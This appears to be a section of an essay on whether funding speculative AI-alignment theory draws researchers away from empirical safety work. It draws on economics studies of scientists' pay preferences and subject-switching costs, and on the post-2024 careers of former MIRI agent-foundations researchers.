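To test whether scientists would accept lower pay for more freedom, Stern compared job offers made to the same person. Comparing the pay of different scientists wouldn't answer the question, because abler people tend to get both higher salaries and more freedom, so the two can rise together even if every individual would give up some pay to be free. He surveyed biologists finishing their first postdoctoral fellowship at leading universities and medical centers, and his main sample was 164 offers to 66 people who had more than one. For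 each offer he recorded the salary, whether the employer allowed and encouraged publication, and whether the scientist could continue earlier projects.

Williams notes that jobs with more scientific freedom paid slightly more across different people, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. But among offers to the same person, those with more freedom paid less. The main estimate was −0.19 on a logarithmic scale, which Williams reads as a discount of about 20% (an exact conversion gives 17%). The result was similar when Stern left out academic jobs, so it doesn't simply reflect low university pay.

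Myers (2024), in *The Economics of Science*, gives a simple version of the model behind this estimate. If a scientist would earn a wage of γ in a job without open science, she earns the following in a job with it:

**Wage = γ × (1 + φβ − α)**

Here α is her taste for science, β is the extra revenue the firm gets from letting her do it, and φ is the share of that revenue she can bargain for. Both α and β are proportions of γ. Only the combination φβ − α can be estimated from Stern's data. If it equals −0.2 and scientists get none of the extra revenue, their taste for science is worth 20% of pay. If they get a share worth 5% of pay, their taste is worth 25%. The wage discount may therefore understate how much scientists value this freedom.

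It may also measure something other than taste, because young scientists need publications to get their next job and might accept a lower salary as an investment in their careers. Williams lists other assumptions: that employers were equally serious about all their offers, that people with several offers resemble those with one, and that the jobs with more freedom didn't differ in other ways that affected pay. Stern tested the first two and found little evidence against them, and he tried to address the third in designing his survey. The main sample had 66 people, so the estimate could still be far off.

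Later studies found wide variation around the average. In Sauermann and Roach's *The Price of Silence*, 1,400 junior life scientists stated the lowest salary they would accept from firms that differed only in their publishing policies. Some needed a large premium to give up publishing, while others seemed to find publishing a burden. Sauermann and Roach then surveyed more than 1,900 science and engineering doctoral candidates for *Not all scientists pay to be scientists* (2014). Some would hardly give up publishing for any salary, but over a third of those most likely to look for industrial research jobs would give it up for no extra pay.

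This variation makes it hard to infer what alignment theorists would do from what the average biologist wants. A 20% pay discount is small next to AI salaries, so better pay could probably persuade a typical scientist to change jobs. But people who stay in small theory groups are not typical. Many who could be tempted by money have presumably left already, and those who remain are likely the ones who care most about choosing their own problems.

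Sauermann and Roach also found that candidates from top institutions, and those who rated their own ability highly, asked for more money to give up publishing and were more expensive to hire even when they could publish. If theorists are similar, the exceptional people whom critics most want to move will also be the hardest to move.

Accepting low pay is, on its own, weak evidence that a researcher is devoted to a subject. Hamermesh (2018), in *Why Are Professors “Poorly Paid”?*, found that American academics earn 15 percentage points less than other doctorate holders with the same demographic characteristics. He attributed as much as a third of the gap to academics' freedom to spread their work over the day and week. A theorist may accept a small grant because she loves the mathematics or because she likes working from home at odd hours, and an empirical team could also let her work that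 way.

Researchers who want freedom don't necessarily want to stay with one subject. In a job-choice experiment with more than 10,000 academic researchers, those early in their careers would give up a good deal of salary for independence and the prospect of tenure, while those later in their careers preferred jobs that made it easy to take up new lines of research. People can also find work they love outside universities. ESMT Berlin's *Talented scientists and engineers join technology startups for love of the job* describes research by Michael Roach and Henry Sauermann on why able people choose startups that pay less than large firms. An empirical safety group that let new staff choose their own questions might attract some theorists who would refuse a job running other people's experiments.

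These studies all concern pay, publishing and independence. None of them measures how much extra pay a theorist would need to run experiments instead of proving theorems, which is the preference that matters most here. Many empirical safety jobs also allow publication and pay well, so a theorist could take one without giving up much of what Stern measured. His result makes it plausible that money alone won't persuade everyone to switch, but it doesn't give a value for m.

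### What theorists say about themselves

Steven Byrnes, the neuroscience-minded researcher in the narrow count, has written openly about his choices. In *My AGI safety research*, his review of 2025, he says he finds neuroscience research much easier and more immediately satisfying than applying the results to technical alignment, which he compares to wading through mud. He spent 2025 on the alignment work anyway because he thought more neuroscience would bring diminishing returns.

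Byrnes gave up work he enjoyed for work he thought more important, which counts against a simple version of "would not" based on taste alone. His beliefs about AI are a bigger obstacle to moving him into experiments on language models. In *My AGI safety research*, he says he expects the main danger to come from a learning algorithm like the one in the human cortex, which he thinks is different from language models and more powerful. Someone who believes this has little reason to spend years testing language models. But new evidence is much more likely to change his beliefs than his tastes.

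His earlier career suggests that he might not otherwise have worked on AI safety full-time. According to *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff*, he has a doctorate in physics and worked at Draper, a nonprofit applied-physics laboratory, from 2015 to 2021. He was already blogging about AI safety as a hobby in 2019. If nobody had been willing to pay for brain-based alignment research in 2021, he would probably have stayed at Draper and kept blogging. He has now spent five years in the field, and he might look for another safety job if his funding ended. A program may therefore draw few researchers away from other safety work when it starts, but more once they have the experience to move to other safety jobs.

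What theorists would do instead also depends partly on why they entered the field. One writer on agent foundations describes its link to alignment as historical and motivational but not technical. People take up the subject to make progress on alignment, but their daily work is studying what agents are. Critics can find some hope in this, since someone who came to reduce the danger from AI might agree to do it another way. Another theorist described the subject as the study of real agents of every kind, including animals, markets and large organizations, and said it focuses on idealized ones because the mathematics is difficult. Someone with interests that broad might be just as happy in economics or biology.

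As mentioned earlier, Abram Demski is interested in doing more interpretability. This slightly supports the critics' view, because he became interested without anyone closing his program.

These are self-reports by interested parties and should carry little weight in estimating m. A researcher who depends on grants for theory has a reason to say she would otherwise leave the field, since that implies the grant isn't drawing her away from urgent work. She may also be sincere but wrong, because people are bad at predicting what they would do after losing a job, and someone who has never tried experiments may not know whether she would like them. Critics who assume that any clever theorist would happily join an empirical team are also guessing, with even less information about the person. What researchers did when their programs closed or shrank is better evidence than the self-reports or the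 critics' guesses.

### Who should choose the research

"Should not" can also mean that researchers do better work when they pick their own problems. Philippe Aghion, Mathias Dewatripont and Jeremy Stein modeled this in 2008, starting from Stern's wage discount. In a firm, managers decide what scientists work on but have to pay extra for that control. In a university, scientists cost less but may work on things that interest them and lead to nothing of practical value.

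Suppose a scientist would choose the practical project 30% of the time, and that working on a project she doesn't want is as bad for her as losing $50,000 a year. A firm that reserves the right to choose her project must pay her about $35,000 a year extra (0.7 × $50,000). A university that lets her choose pays no premium but gets the practical work only 30% of the time.

Whether control is worth the money depends on how close the research is to paying off. Williams gives the example of a drug that will be worth $10 billion if ten stages of research all succeed. If each stage has an even chance, a figure added here for illustration, the project is worth $5 billion at the start of the last stage but only about $10 million at the start of the first. Saving on salaries isn't worth risking the drug at the last stage, but at the first, a few million dollars of extra pay would use up much of the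 expected value, so it makes more sense to let scientists follow their interests.

By this reasoning, a funder should direct the people working on urgent experiments and give theorists freedom. But a critic can use the same model to argue for directing theorists sooner. Aghion and his colleagues show that the switch from free to directed research should come earlier when the final prize is larger, and people who worry about AI catastrophe think the prize is enormous. The model also assumes that the stages lead to a useful result. If nobody can say what the second stage of an agent-foundations program would be, the comparison with drug development doesn't help the program's defenders much.

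Another argument for leaving theorists alone is that a field needs people in unfashionable areas. Myers summarizes a 2011 model by Daron Acemoglu in which a scientist divides her time between a technology that people will buy now and one that may only become useful later. If she improves the later technology, someone else may build on her work and overtake her before the technology sells. Society still benefits from her work, but she isn't rewarded for it. She therefore spends less time on the later technology than would be best for society, and the shortfall grows as competition increases. Some scientists stay in areas that aren't profitable yet because they have stubborn preferences, make unusual forecasts or find it hard to change subject, and this helps to correct the shortfall.

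One mathematician who works on AI safety, though not on agent foundations, made a similar case in the discussion of Manheim's post. He expects alignment problems to arrive in waves, and thinks abstract theory may be one of the few guides to the later ones, where people's intuitions will stop working. He thinks it would be foolish to solve the early waves and have nothing ready for the next.

If *The Field of AI Alignment* is right that researchers drift towards easy problems, a theorist who switches to experiments may be giving up valuable work for research that misses the important problems. But the post mostly assumes this drift and does not try to convince people who disagree. It also says that most researchers have some story about why their own work is an exception, and theorists presumably do too.

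Acemoglu's model gives a firmer reason for keeping some people on long-range work, but a funder can't use it to decide whether 14 theorists are too few or 34 too many. Samuel Kortum, commenting on the model, asked how much scientists gain from learning from others in the same area. If they gain a lot, each person in a crowded area can be more productive, and a theorist working almost alone misses that benefit.

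## What it costs a scientist to change subject

A theorist who decides to run experiments still has to learn to do them well. Some of her skills won't be useful in the new work, and few people in the field will know her. Economists and other researchers have measured what scientists in general lose by such moves, but not what alignment researchers lose. They studied biologists, physicists, mathematicians and doctoral students, and some of their results apply to alignment researchers better than others.

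### The pivot penalty

Hill, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *The Pivot Penalty in Research*, used 25.8 million papers to see how a paper fares when its author has moved away from earlier work. They call such a move a pivot and measure its size by the journals a paper cites. For each author, they compare the mix of journals cited in the new paper with the mix cited in earlier ones:

**Pivot size = 1 − (new · old) / (|new| × |old|)**

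Here "old" and "new" list how many references went to each journal, and the fraction is their cosine similarity, a standard measure of how closely two lists match. A pivot of 0 means the lists contain the same journals in the same proportions, and a pivot of 1 means they have no journals in common.

Suppose 80% of a mathematician's past references were to a mathematics journal and 20% to a machine-learning journal. If her next paper reverses those shares, the similarity is 0.32 / 0.68 = 0.47 and the pivot is 0.53. If it cites only the machine-learning journal, the pivot is 0.76.

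Hill and colleagues count a paper as a hit if it is among the 5% most cited in its field and year. Among papers with the smallest pivots, 7.4% were hits, compared with 2.2% of those with the largest. This penalty has grown over the decades and also appears in patents.

The people who make large pivots may be weaker researchers, or have less money and fewer good colleagues. Comparing papers by the same person controls for much of this and narrows the gap. The largest pivots then produce hits about 45% as often as the smallest, up from 30% in the raw figures. But a scientist may also change subject because she has run out of ideas in her old one, in which case she would have done worse even if she had stayed.

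To get around this, Hill and colleagues looked at retractions. When a journal withdraws a paper, other scientists who were building on it lose part of the basis for their work through no fault of their own. These scientists moved further from their earlier subjects than comparable researchers did, and the impact of their work fell. This is the paper's closest evidence for what would happen if a funder closed a theory program, because the scientists were pushed out of a subject rather than attracted to a new one. The test isn't clean, because a retraction can also damage the reputation of related work, which would lower citations even for scientists who didn't change subject.

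COVID-19 drew researchers towards a problem that suddenly mattered a great deal. Papers on it were cited far more than other papers, but the researchers who wrote them had usually moved far from their previous work, and the larger moves offset most of the citation advantage. Critics of speculative programs want able people to make a similar move in AI safety, dropping their current work to deal with an emergency. The pandemic suggests that such people do useful work, but less of it than the urgency of the problem would suggest.

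Hill and colleagues find the penalty in every field they examined and at every career stage, so it isn't just a problem of older scientists set in their ways. They also find it among more and less productive scientists, and with and without funding or collaborators.

### A rough figure for relative output

The formula for the loss uses the ratio of what a theorist would produce to what an established empirical researcher produces. Dividing 2.2 by 7.4 gives a ratio of about 0.30, and the comparison within one person's work gives about 0.45. Replacing the invented 0.5 with these values lowers the loss in the worked example from 3.4 researcher-years to 2.0 or 3.1, respectively.

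Both figures are illustrative and could be too low or too high. They compare the two ends of the scale, but most theorists would fall somewhere between. A researcher at Timaeus, who already works with real networks, would barely change subject, while a logician might make nearly the largest pivot. The established empirical researcher isn't always at the low end of the scale either, since people who work on language models also change topics. About 5% of all papers are hits by definition, so the raw rate for the largest pivots is 0.44 of the average rather than 0.30.

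A hit rate also leaves out the value of papers that are not hits, which make up most papers and are sometimes useful. Suppose hits account for half the value of a researcher's work, and that after a large pivot she produces them at 0.45 of her former rate while her other papers lose a tenth of their value. Her work is then worth 0.5 × 0.45 + 0.5 × 0.9, or about 0.68, of what it was before. If nearly all the value of science is in the hits, as many people in alignment believe, 0.45 is the better guess. Both estimates omit the time her new colleagues spend teaching her and the possibility that she publishes nothing in her first year.

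The figure of 0.45 also compares a person with herself. If a theorist would have been twice as productive as an ordinary experimenter had she trained as one, then at 45% of that level she would still produce 90% as much as the ordinary experimenter. A critic who thinks the theorists are exceptional could therefore accept the whole pivot penalty and still want to hire them.

A more serious limitation is that the measure scores individual papers, while a funder cares about what happens over several years. Once a mathematician has written a few papers on language models, they become part of her record, and the next one no longer counts as a large pivot. The low hit rate therefore applies to her first papers in the new subject and is little evidence of how she does after five years there. Some recovery seems likely. In a made-up example, if she produced 0.45 of a normal output in her first year,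 0.7 in her second and 0.9 from then on, she would average 0.58 over two years and 0.77 over five.

Citations are a questionable measure of output because they partly reflect who knows whom. Hill and colleagues find support for the idea that researchers who pivot leave behind their expertise, reputation and professional contacts. Only the loss of expertise clearly makes the research worse. A newcomer without contacts may do equally good work that fewer people read, which matters more for her career than for whether a model is safe. But a safety result doesn't make anyone safer if nobody at an AI company reads it, so some of the citation penalty for being unknown reflects a real loss.

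Journals are also a rough stand-in for subjects. A scientist can take up a completely new problem and keep citing the same mathematics journals, or cite new journals while working on the same problem. The measure would work especially badly in alignment, where a lot of the work appears as preprints and forum posts.

### What beginners lose

Many people in AI safety are early in their careers, when they have less expertise to lose. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (Xiang, David and colleagues, 2026) examines this stage using all 171,347 doctoral applications to one large American university between 2013 and 2023. In 38.5% of them, the applicant wanted to study a different subject from that of their last degree. The paper measures the distance between the two subjects by comparing the text of published abstracts from each.

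Among applicants with similar records applying to the same program in the same year, an average-sized pivot lowered the chance of admission by 0.8 percentage points, from a base of 15%. That is about as much as a 0.06-point drop in undergraduate grade point average. Once enrolled, the average pivoter was 10.7% less likely to graduate at any given time, though the data are consistent with anything from about 1% to 19%.

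Pivoters took longer than other students, but they published about as much and were cited about as often. They were no more likely to do spectacularly well, so there is no sign here that changing field is a high-risk route to exceptional success.

This looks milder than the pivot penalty, possibly for two reasons. A doctoral program gives people years of training in the new subject before anyone judges their work, whereas Hill and colleagues count papers from the moment of arrival. The university had also rejected most applicants, so those who enrolled were people whose move a committee had found promising. They had not been selected for better grades beforehand, however, since people applying across subjects had slightly lower averages than the rest.

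Together, the two studies suggest that much of what scientists lose by changing subject early in their careers is time. A 23-year-old mathematician who wants to study language models will probably become about as good at it as her classmates, but a little later. The studies don't justify the same conclusion about a 40-year-old, who won't spend another five years as a student.

Applicants seemed to benefit from having a recommender who had published in the target subject. Their admission penalty was about three-quarters smaller, a difference that was statistically significant under the two alternative measures of distance but not under the main one.

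### What it takes to move someone

Hill and colleagues measured what happens to scientists after they change subject, while Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, asked how much money it takes to get them to change. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of biomedical research, mostly pays for projects that scientists propose themselves. It also sets aside money for topics it chooses, such as treatments for opioid abuse or brain tumors in children. Each topic typically gets $2–3 million, and scientists decide whether to compete for it.

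Myers measured how similar each scientist's publications were to the research the NIH was asking for. If a scientist passed up a well-funded competition on a slightly unfamiliar topic, the money wasn't enough to make up for the trouble of adjusting. He combined many such decisions, allowing for how many rivals each scientist expected to face, to estimate how much money it takes to get a scientist to change direction by a given amount. *Scientist led or mission oriented* (2019), his own account of the research, puts the figure at roughly $4 million for a 30% change. Changes of that size are common, but the NIH's ordinary grants are much smaller than $4 million.

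Scientists' decisions to apply depended far more on how similar their work was to the requested topic than on money. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) reports that being in the top 1% of scientists by similarity to the topic had about 100 times the effect on applying as being at the 80th percentile. A funder who advertises a new topic will therefore mostly hear from people who were already working on something close to it.

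Myers compared NIH applicants whose proposals were equally good but whose chances of funding differed because of unrelated budget limits. The winners published more, and their papers were closer to what the NIH had wanted, but both effects faded after four to five years. A theorist who is paid to run experiments for two years may likewise return to theory afterwards.

The $4 million figure shouldn't be applied directly to alignment, because it is grant money for a whole biomedical laboratory, with its staff and equipment, and a mathematician has much less to dismantle. NIH applicants could also usually seek a grant for their existing work, so the targeted money had to be more attractive than that. A theorist whose only funder has just closed her program is in a weaker position and would probably move for less. The estimate also can't separate the effort of learning a new subject from a scientist's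 dislike of it, which is partly the matter of preference discussed earlier. The size of the figure also depends on how it is expressed. In the abstract of an earlier draft, which appears in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), a change of one standard deviation requires an extra $1 million a year, four times the usual funding.

Myers also estimated how productive the grants were, and these results help the critics of speculative programs. More productive scientists pursued the targeted grants, which may have more than made up for the extra cost of directing research. In the earlier draft he had called the costs and benefits of directed and undirected research "quite similar", so his revisions made the case for directing scientists somewhat stronger. If safety funders saw the same pattern, a well-funded call for experiments could be worthwhile even though it persuaded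 very few theorists to switch, because it would attract strong researchers from nearby subjects.

### Mathematicians who moved anyway

People change subject when staying becomes unattractive enough. After the Soviet Union collapsed, nearly 10% of its mathematicians left, according to the National Bureau of Economic Research digest *Labor Market Mobility in "Idea Space"*. American mathematicians in the same fields came to publish less, as described in the earlier discussion of crowding. In *Cognitive Mobility* (2015), Borjas and Doran studied how the Americans responded.

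Borjas and Doran found that American mathematicians moved away from the fields that received many Soviet émigrés. The émigrés brought new techniques and problems, so Americans might have moved towards those fields to learn from the newcomers, but the newcomers also competed for the same journal pages, jobs and unsolved problems. The diminishing returns from this crowding outweighed whatever Americans gained from having the émigrés nearby.

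This study is the best evidence that a mathematician's choice of problem is not fixed. It covers mathematicians, which most of the other studies don't, and it examines a shock that nobody in American mathematics had planned. But the Americans moved from one part of mathematics to another, keeping most of their training and usually their jobs. Moving from proving theorems about idealized agents to debugging a training run is a much larger change. Some of the Americans also fared badly. Borjas and Doran found in *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians* that those whose work overlapped with the émigrés' were more likely to move to lower-quality institutions or stop publishing actively.

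The same result also shows what can happen in a field that receives people. If many theorists crowded into one area of safety experiments, some researchers already there might leave for a less crowded one, and the area would gain fewer people than it appeared to. With 34 people spread over a field of about 600, the effect would be slight, but it could matter more if they all joined the same small subject.

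### Evidence that moving pays

A 2025 study by Yang in *Information Processing & Management* links changing subject to more disruptive research. Later papers tend to cite disruptive work without also citing what came before it, as if it had replaced its predecessors. *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (2026) reports that Yang analyzed 27.6 million papers that 1.4 million scientists published between 1950 and 2020, and that an increase of one standard deviation in topic switching went with a 39% higher likelihood that a paper was disruptive.

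So switching subjects can make a scientist's paper less likely to be highly cited but more likely to change the direction of a subject. If AI safety mainly needs new directions, judging by hit rates could make switching look more harmful than it is, or harmful when it actually helps. That would strengthen the critics' case, since a theorist might bring something to experiments that the experimenters lack, but it would equally strengthen the case for recruiting outsiders to work on theory.

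There are reasons to be careful with the 39% figure. Scientists who switch topics often may be more original to begin with, and one standard deviation of ordinary topic switching is a much smaller change than a change of profession. The disruption measure also has critics, and some of its results are puzzling. Li, Lin and Wu (2025) examined 49 million scholarly works and found that papers combining ideas in unusual ways were less disruptive in every field and period studied, even though such combinations are one of the main things outsiders are supposed to contribute.

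In *The Longevity of Innovation*, Lin, Risha and colleagues (2026) found that, among 3 million scientists, those who moved between fields were more likely to keep producing innovative work throughout their careers, while specialists became less innovative with age. This pattern spans decades, so it is weak evidence about the first two years after a move.

The timing of a move may explain some of the conflict. *Increasing trend of scientists to switch between topics* (2018) found that scientists who switched often in the first 12 years of their careers published fewer papers, with fewer citations per paper. Those who switched often later in their careers published more papers, but still with fewer citations per paper. Mattsson and Shibayama (2025), in *Shaping scientific careers*, surveyed 270 life scientists and found that spending longer on a first topic made later work more novel, up to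 a point after which people seemed to get locked in. On this evidence, a new theorist should probably learn one subject properly before leaving it, but not wait too long to leave.

How far a scientist moves matters as well as when. *Conservative adventurers have more future academic impact* (Yang, Ke and colleagues, 2023) measured separately how often scientists changed topics and how far they moved. Those who changed often but stayed in closely related areas did best, and their future papers received up to 19% more citations than other scientists' papers. The paper gives statistics to machine learning as an example of a short move and acoustics to lasers as an example of a long one, though a layperson might think of those two branches of physics as neighbors.

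The same paper gives a reason for caution about all this research. Frequent switchers in its data at first appeared to do worse than others, but the difference disappeared once Yang and colleagues accounted for already successful scientists tending not to switch. This result is about how often people switch, so it doesn't overturn the penalty for moving a long way, which Hill and colleagues also found within single careers. But it does make the raw figure of 0.30 hard to take at face value.

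### Does a young field work the same way?

All these studies describe established sciences, where a specialist may have spent 15 years learning what a newcomer doesn't know. Today's language models are too new for anyone to have that much experience with them, so a newcomer should be less far behind and can catch up by reading a few years of papers. This is a good reason to think the penalty is lower in empirical safety work than in biomedicine.

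A scientist may still need time to retrain when the new field is young. Running a large training experiment depends on programming, statistics and a feel for what goes wrong, skills that people in machine learning were building long before chatbots existed. A young field also has fewer textbooks and less agreement on what good work looks like, so a newcomer has to learn more from colleagues.

There are some signs that scientists are now moving further between subjects than they used to. *Scientific exploration, collaboration and labor division in the large language model era* (2026) reports that the average pivot among senior authors rose from 0.223 in 2022 to 0.256 in 2025, while junior authors' pivots hardly changed. The increase was largest in the physical sciences, a category that includes mathematics and computer science. Language models may be helping experienced researchers navigate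 unfamiliar literature, and many of these researchers may simply have started writing about AI. Larger moves don't prove that moving has become easier, and an average pivot of 0.256 is still small.

*Asymmetric Impact of Basic Scientists during Applied Shift* (2025) finds that scientists often shift from basic to applied research as their careers go on, and gives the example of Demis Hassabis, who went from cognitive neuroscience to founding DeepMind. Moving from alignment theory to experiments would therefore be fairly normal for a scientist, which supports the critics' case. But the scientists in that study mostly chose when to move and what to do next.

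### The cost falls on newcomers too

This evidence gives some support to defenders of speculative programs. If a researcher who moves to a distant subject loses half of her output for a year or two, then a funder that closes a theory program will get less work from its members than it would expect from their number, even if all of them agree to run experiments.

But the same penalty applies to a physicist or neuroscientist who leaves her own subject to work on alignment. If a program's backers say that its mathematicians would be poor experimenters because they lack the training, they should expect physicists to be poor alignment theorists for the same reason.

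Defenders of speculative programs argue that the work can stay close to what people already know. A neuroscientist who studies the brain circuits behind social instincts can keep reading the same journals and using the same methods for a new purpose, and a mathematician who proves theorems about learning can keep doing so. On this view, speculative programs let the field draw on people whose skills it would otherwise not use, and those people give up little by joining.

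Steven Byrnes has a doctorate in physics and spent years learning neuroscience for the brain research that now seems like his natural subject. He would have to retrain again to run experiments on language models. For someone like him, the years already spent are a reason to stay, although they aren't evidence that his research is worth doing.

Experiments can also be close to a newcomer's training. Interpretability researchers record the activity inside a network, which a neuroscientist would find familiar, and physicists are used to fitting simple laws to messy measurements. Defenders overstate the difficulty of moving into experiments when they compare a comfortable theory program with the least familiar kind of engineering. If a physicist can start on either theory or experiments with about the same effort, the choice depends on which work is more valuable.

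The pivot penalty makes a theorist look like a poor hire for an empirical team only if the alternative is someone who has been doing the experiments for years. A team that turns her down because she would start at 0.45 may fill the post with a recent physics graduate who starts no higher. The theorist may even be ahead of the graduate, since she already knows why people worry about deception and what other researchers have tried.

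### Keeping different kinds of scientist in place

One possible response to the pivot penalty is to reduce it. Academica's *We must address the “pivot penalty” that affects researchers exploring new fields* summarizes a *Nature* editorial arguing that institutions should encourage and reward scientists who explore new fields. Myers knows of no grant from a major science agency meant only to let a laboratory change its focus, since funders nearly always want research in return. A safety funder who wanted theorists to change subject could pay for a year of learning and expect no papers.

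Hill and colleagues instead conclude that if scientists adapt slowly and lose a lot when they change subject, and nobody knows what problem will come next, a society should keep a diverse set of scientists in place beforehand. When a new coronavirus appears, it is much better to have some coronavirus specialists already than to retrain people who study something else.

Applied to alignment, this is one of the better arguments for paying a few theorists, because it doesn't require anyone to believe that theory is the most promising approach today. It does require something else, which a small model brings out. Suppose the field will eventually learn whether it needs theory or experiments, and the chance that it needs theory is p. If it needs experiments, a trained experimenter is worth 1. If it needs theory, a trained theorist is worth V. Anyone with the wrong training can switch at that point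 but keeps only a share r of the value. Leaving aside what people produce in the meantime:

- Someone trained as a theorist is worth pV + (1 − p)r on average.
- Someone trained as an experimenter is worth (1 − p) + prV.

The theorist is worth more whenever pV is greater than 1 − p, regardless of the switching cost. If V is 1, the field should train a theorist only if it is more likely than not to need theory. If V is 10, a chance of about 9% that it will need theory is enough.

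How much is at stake depends on r, the share of their value that people keep when they switch. With p at 20% and V at 10, training one more theorist instead of one more experimenter gains 0.66 if r is 45%, but only 0.12 if r is 90%, because the field can then correct its mistake later with little loss. The pivot penalty is therefore a good reason to think hard about the mix of researchers in advance, but it doesn't determine what the mix should be. Someone who thinks theory has a 1% chance of mattering will read the same evidence as a reason to train more experimenters now.

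V is probably high for the first few theorists and much lower for the fiftieth. If everyone turned out to need a proof, having five people who understood the subject would be far better than having none, but going from 50 to 55 would change little. This favors a small reserve over a large program. Critics could add that the world's mathematics departments are already a reserve that alignment funders don't have to pay for. But most of those mathematicians have never thought about alignment and would face a pivot penalty too.

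The reserve of expertise also has to be in the right subject. Scientists could study coronaviruses before 2020 because the viruses already existed. Someone who spends ten years on tiling agents is preparing for a problem that may never take the form she expects, and if it doesn't, she would have to change subject like everyone else.

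## How researchers have moved into and within AI safety

Some alignment researchers have written about their own moves. The closest thing to a test of whether theory programs keep people from doing experimental work came in 2024, when the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which pioneered agent foundations, stopped funding it. If theory programs do have this effect, some of MIRI's theorists should have joined empirical teams afterwards.

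### The end of MIRI's agent foundations team

MIRI (2024) announced in its June newsletter that the team, including Scott Garrabrant, would leave at the end of the month. Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had set up the team, had become increasingly pessimistic about the chances of this kind of work yielding significant results in time. MIRI's senior leaders considered changing the team's focus or keeping it as a separate group with its own restricted funding, but decided against both. They expected the members to continue their work as independent researchers.

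MIRI (2024) reported in December that it had just over two years of reserves, more than it usually had when it ran fundraisers, so lack of money doesn't explain the decision. It had chosen to spend its money on informing policymakers and the public instead.

Abram Demski considered doing more interpretability work in 2023, and leaving MIRI in 2024 gave him an opportunity to switch. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (Demski, 2024), written in August, he said he had been out of a job for a little over a month and had no funding yet. Several people inside and outside MIRI had told him he would do more good by continuing roughly as before than by changing direction. He expected to keep working on tiling agents, though he was also interested in using modern AI to speed up safety research.

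He kept working on them. In *Understanding Trust project update* (Demski, 2026), he reported that he had found funding for 2025 and 2026. By then he had published two papers on when an agent can trust itself or another agent, and had mentored four people, two of whom became his co-authors. He had also written up some ideas for machine-learning research, and someone else was interested in running the experiments. *Abram Demski*, his mentor page at MATS, a training program for new safety researchers, describes the machine-learning work as a second line of work, in which he guesses what advice for people building AI would follow from a finished theory and looks for ideas they could test now. Applicants to work with him must still be able to read and write proofs.

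Sam Eisenstat, another former MIRI researcher, also kept doing theoretical work. *Condensation* (Demski, 2025) explains his mathematical account of how minds form concepts. He was still working on the subject in September 2026, when he gave a talk that started from the experimental finding that different neural networks learn representations that partly match each other and human concepts. *Concepts, information, and objectivity* (Eisenstat, 2026) proves that under certain conditions two models of the same data must have approximately matching hidden variables. Eisenstat follows the experiments, as one commenter in the interpretability debate hoped theorists would.

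Tsvi Benson-Tilsen left AI research altogether. He had studied mathematics and was on leave from a doctoral program in logic when he joined MIRI in June 2017, according to Foresight Institute's *Tsvi Benson-Tilsen*. Doom Debates' *Former MIRI Researcher Solving AI Alignment by Engineering Smarter Human Babies* (2025) says he spent seven years there before co-founding the Berkeley Genomics Project, which hopes that genetically enhanced humans will be better able to solve alignment. His profile on a funding site, also titled *Tsvi Benson-Tilsen*, still gives reducing the risk from AI as his aim. Seven years from June 2017 would put his departure at about the time the team left, but he may have gone earlier.

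| Former MIRI theorist | Later work | Moved to experiments? |
|---|---|---|
| Abram Demski | Agent foundations, with some ideas for experiments | Not as his main work |
| Sam Eisenstat | Theory of concepts | No |
| Tsvi Benson-Tilsen | Human intelligence enhancement | No |
| Scott Garrabrant | Planned to continue independently | Not in his plans at the time |

Defenders of speculative programs would have predicted this, but the group is tiny. Without Garrabrant, for whom the table gives only a plan, it has three people. As in the earlier example of three exceptional theorists, if each had a 40% chance of moving to experiments, there would still be about a one in five chance that none did. The closure makes a very high value of m, the share who would otherwise do empirical safety work, hard to believe for specialists like these, but three cases are too few to distinguish 10% from 40%.

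The people still at MIRI in 2024 were also unlikely to be typical. MIRI's end-of-year update (2024) dates the first cuts to alignment research to late 2020 and 2021. Anyone half-inclined to do something else had three years of warning, so those who remained were probably the most attached to theory. A program that closed without warning in its second year might release more people willing to run experiments.

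Theory kept some funding after MIRI withdrew. In the comments on MIRI's newsletter (2024), one participant described setting up AFFINE, the Agent Foundations Field Network, which applied for a grant on behalf of several former MIRI researchers. It received relatively little, and the researchers mostly had to apply for money separately. Demski eventually became a research scientist at AFFINE. The closure therefore shows what some theorists do when one employer stops supporting their work but other donors don't. If every funder stopped paying for theory, as a critic might want, more theorists might look for jobs in experimental research.

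Although Demski kept the same subject, he wrote that dealing with MIRI's decision, and later applying for grants and looking for a job, had taken up much of his research time in the first half of 2024. Suppose that each of four theorists loses three months of work when a program closes, and that one of them then becomes an experimenter who, after the usual discounts, counts as a quarter of an established one. The field immediately loses one researcher-year of theory and takes four years to gain one researcher-year of experiments. Funders should count the lost theory work unless they believe it is worthless.

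### A team of beginners

MIRI had also run a younger theory team, whose members took more varied paths. Thomas Kwa described his year on it in *Thomas Kwa’s MIRI research experience* (Bird Concept, Kwa and Raemon, 2023). He started in September 2022 with Vivek Hebbar and Peter Barnett, and James Lucassen, Thomas Larsen and Jeremy Gillen joined later. They wanted fundamental insights into how an idealized goal-directed mind works. Soares advised them about four hours a day, one week in every six.

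The project went badly. Kwa said the team would study a problem for a few days to a few months, find that it was intractable or wasn't what they wanted, and drop it. They had few concrete problems to solve and rarely knew whether they were making progress. Most had little research experience. Kwa went part-time in March 2023 and left in September, looking for "projects with better feedback loops". He was most excited about interpretability and AI control.

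He moved quickly to experiments. The research group FAR.AI's page *Thomas Kwa* lists an interpretability benchmark from July 2024, about ten months after he left MIRI. It consists of small networks whose inner workings researchers already know, so they can check whether an interpretability method finds the right answer. According to METR's page *Thomas Kwa*, he worked on interpretability through MATS before joining METR, which measures what AI systems can do. By 2025 he was first author of a paper on the length of software tasks that AI can complete, according to ML Anthology's *Kwa, Thomas*.

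Kwa was unimpressed by what the team produced but said the theoretical work had taught him to think more concretely about cognition. A second paper from 2024 examined a common safeguard in training from human feedback, which penalizes a model for straying too far from its original behavior. Kwa and his co-authors showed that the safeguard can fail when the errors in the reward are heavy-tailed, meaning that very large errors are not rare enough. This is a mathematical result about a method that AI companies use, and Kwa's year of thinking about optimization had prepared him well to work on it.

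Kwa is the clearest case of a speculative program occupying a researcher who later moved to experiments, but he isn't typical of the theorists critics usually have in mind. He had a computer science degree and had been a theorist for about a year. His year at MIRI was a detour at the start of his career, and it ended without anyone having to close the program.

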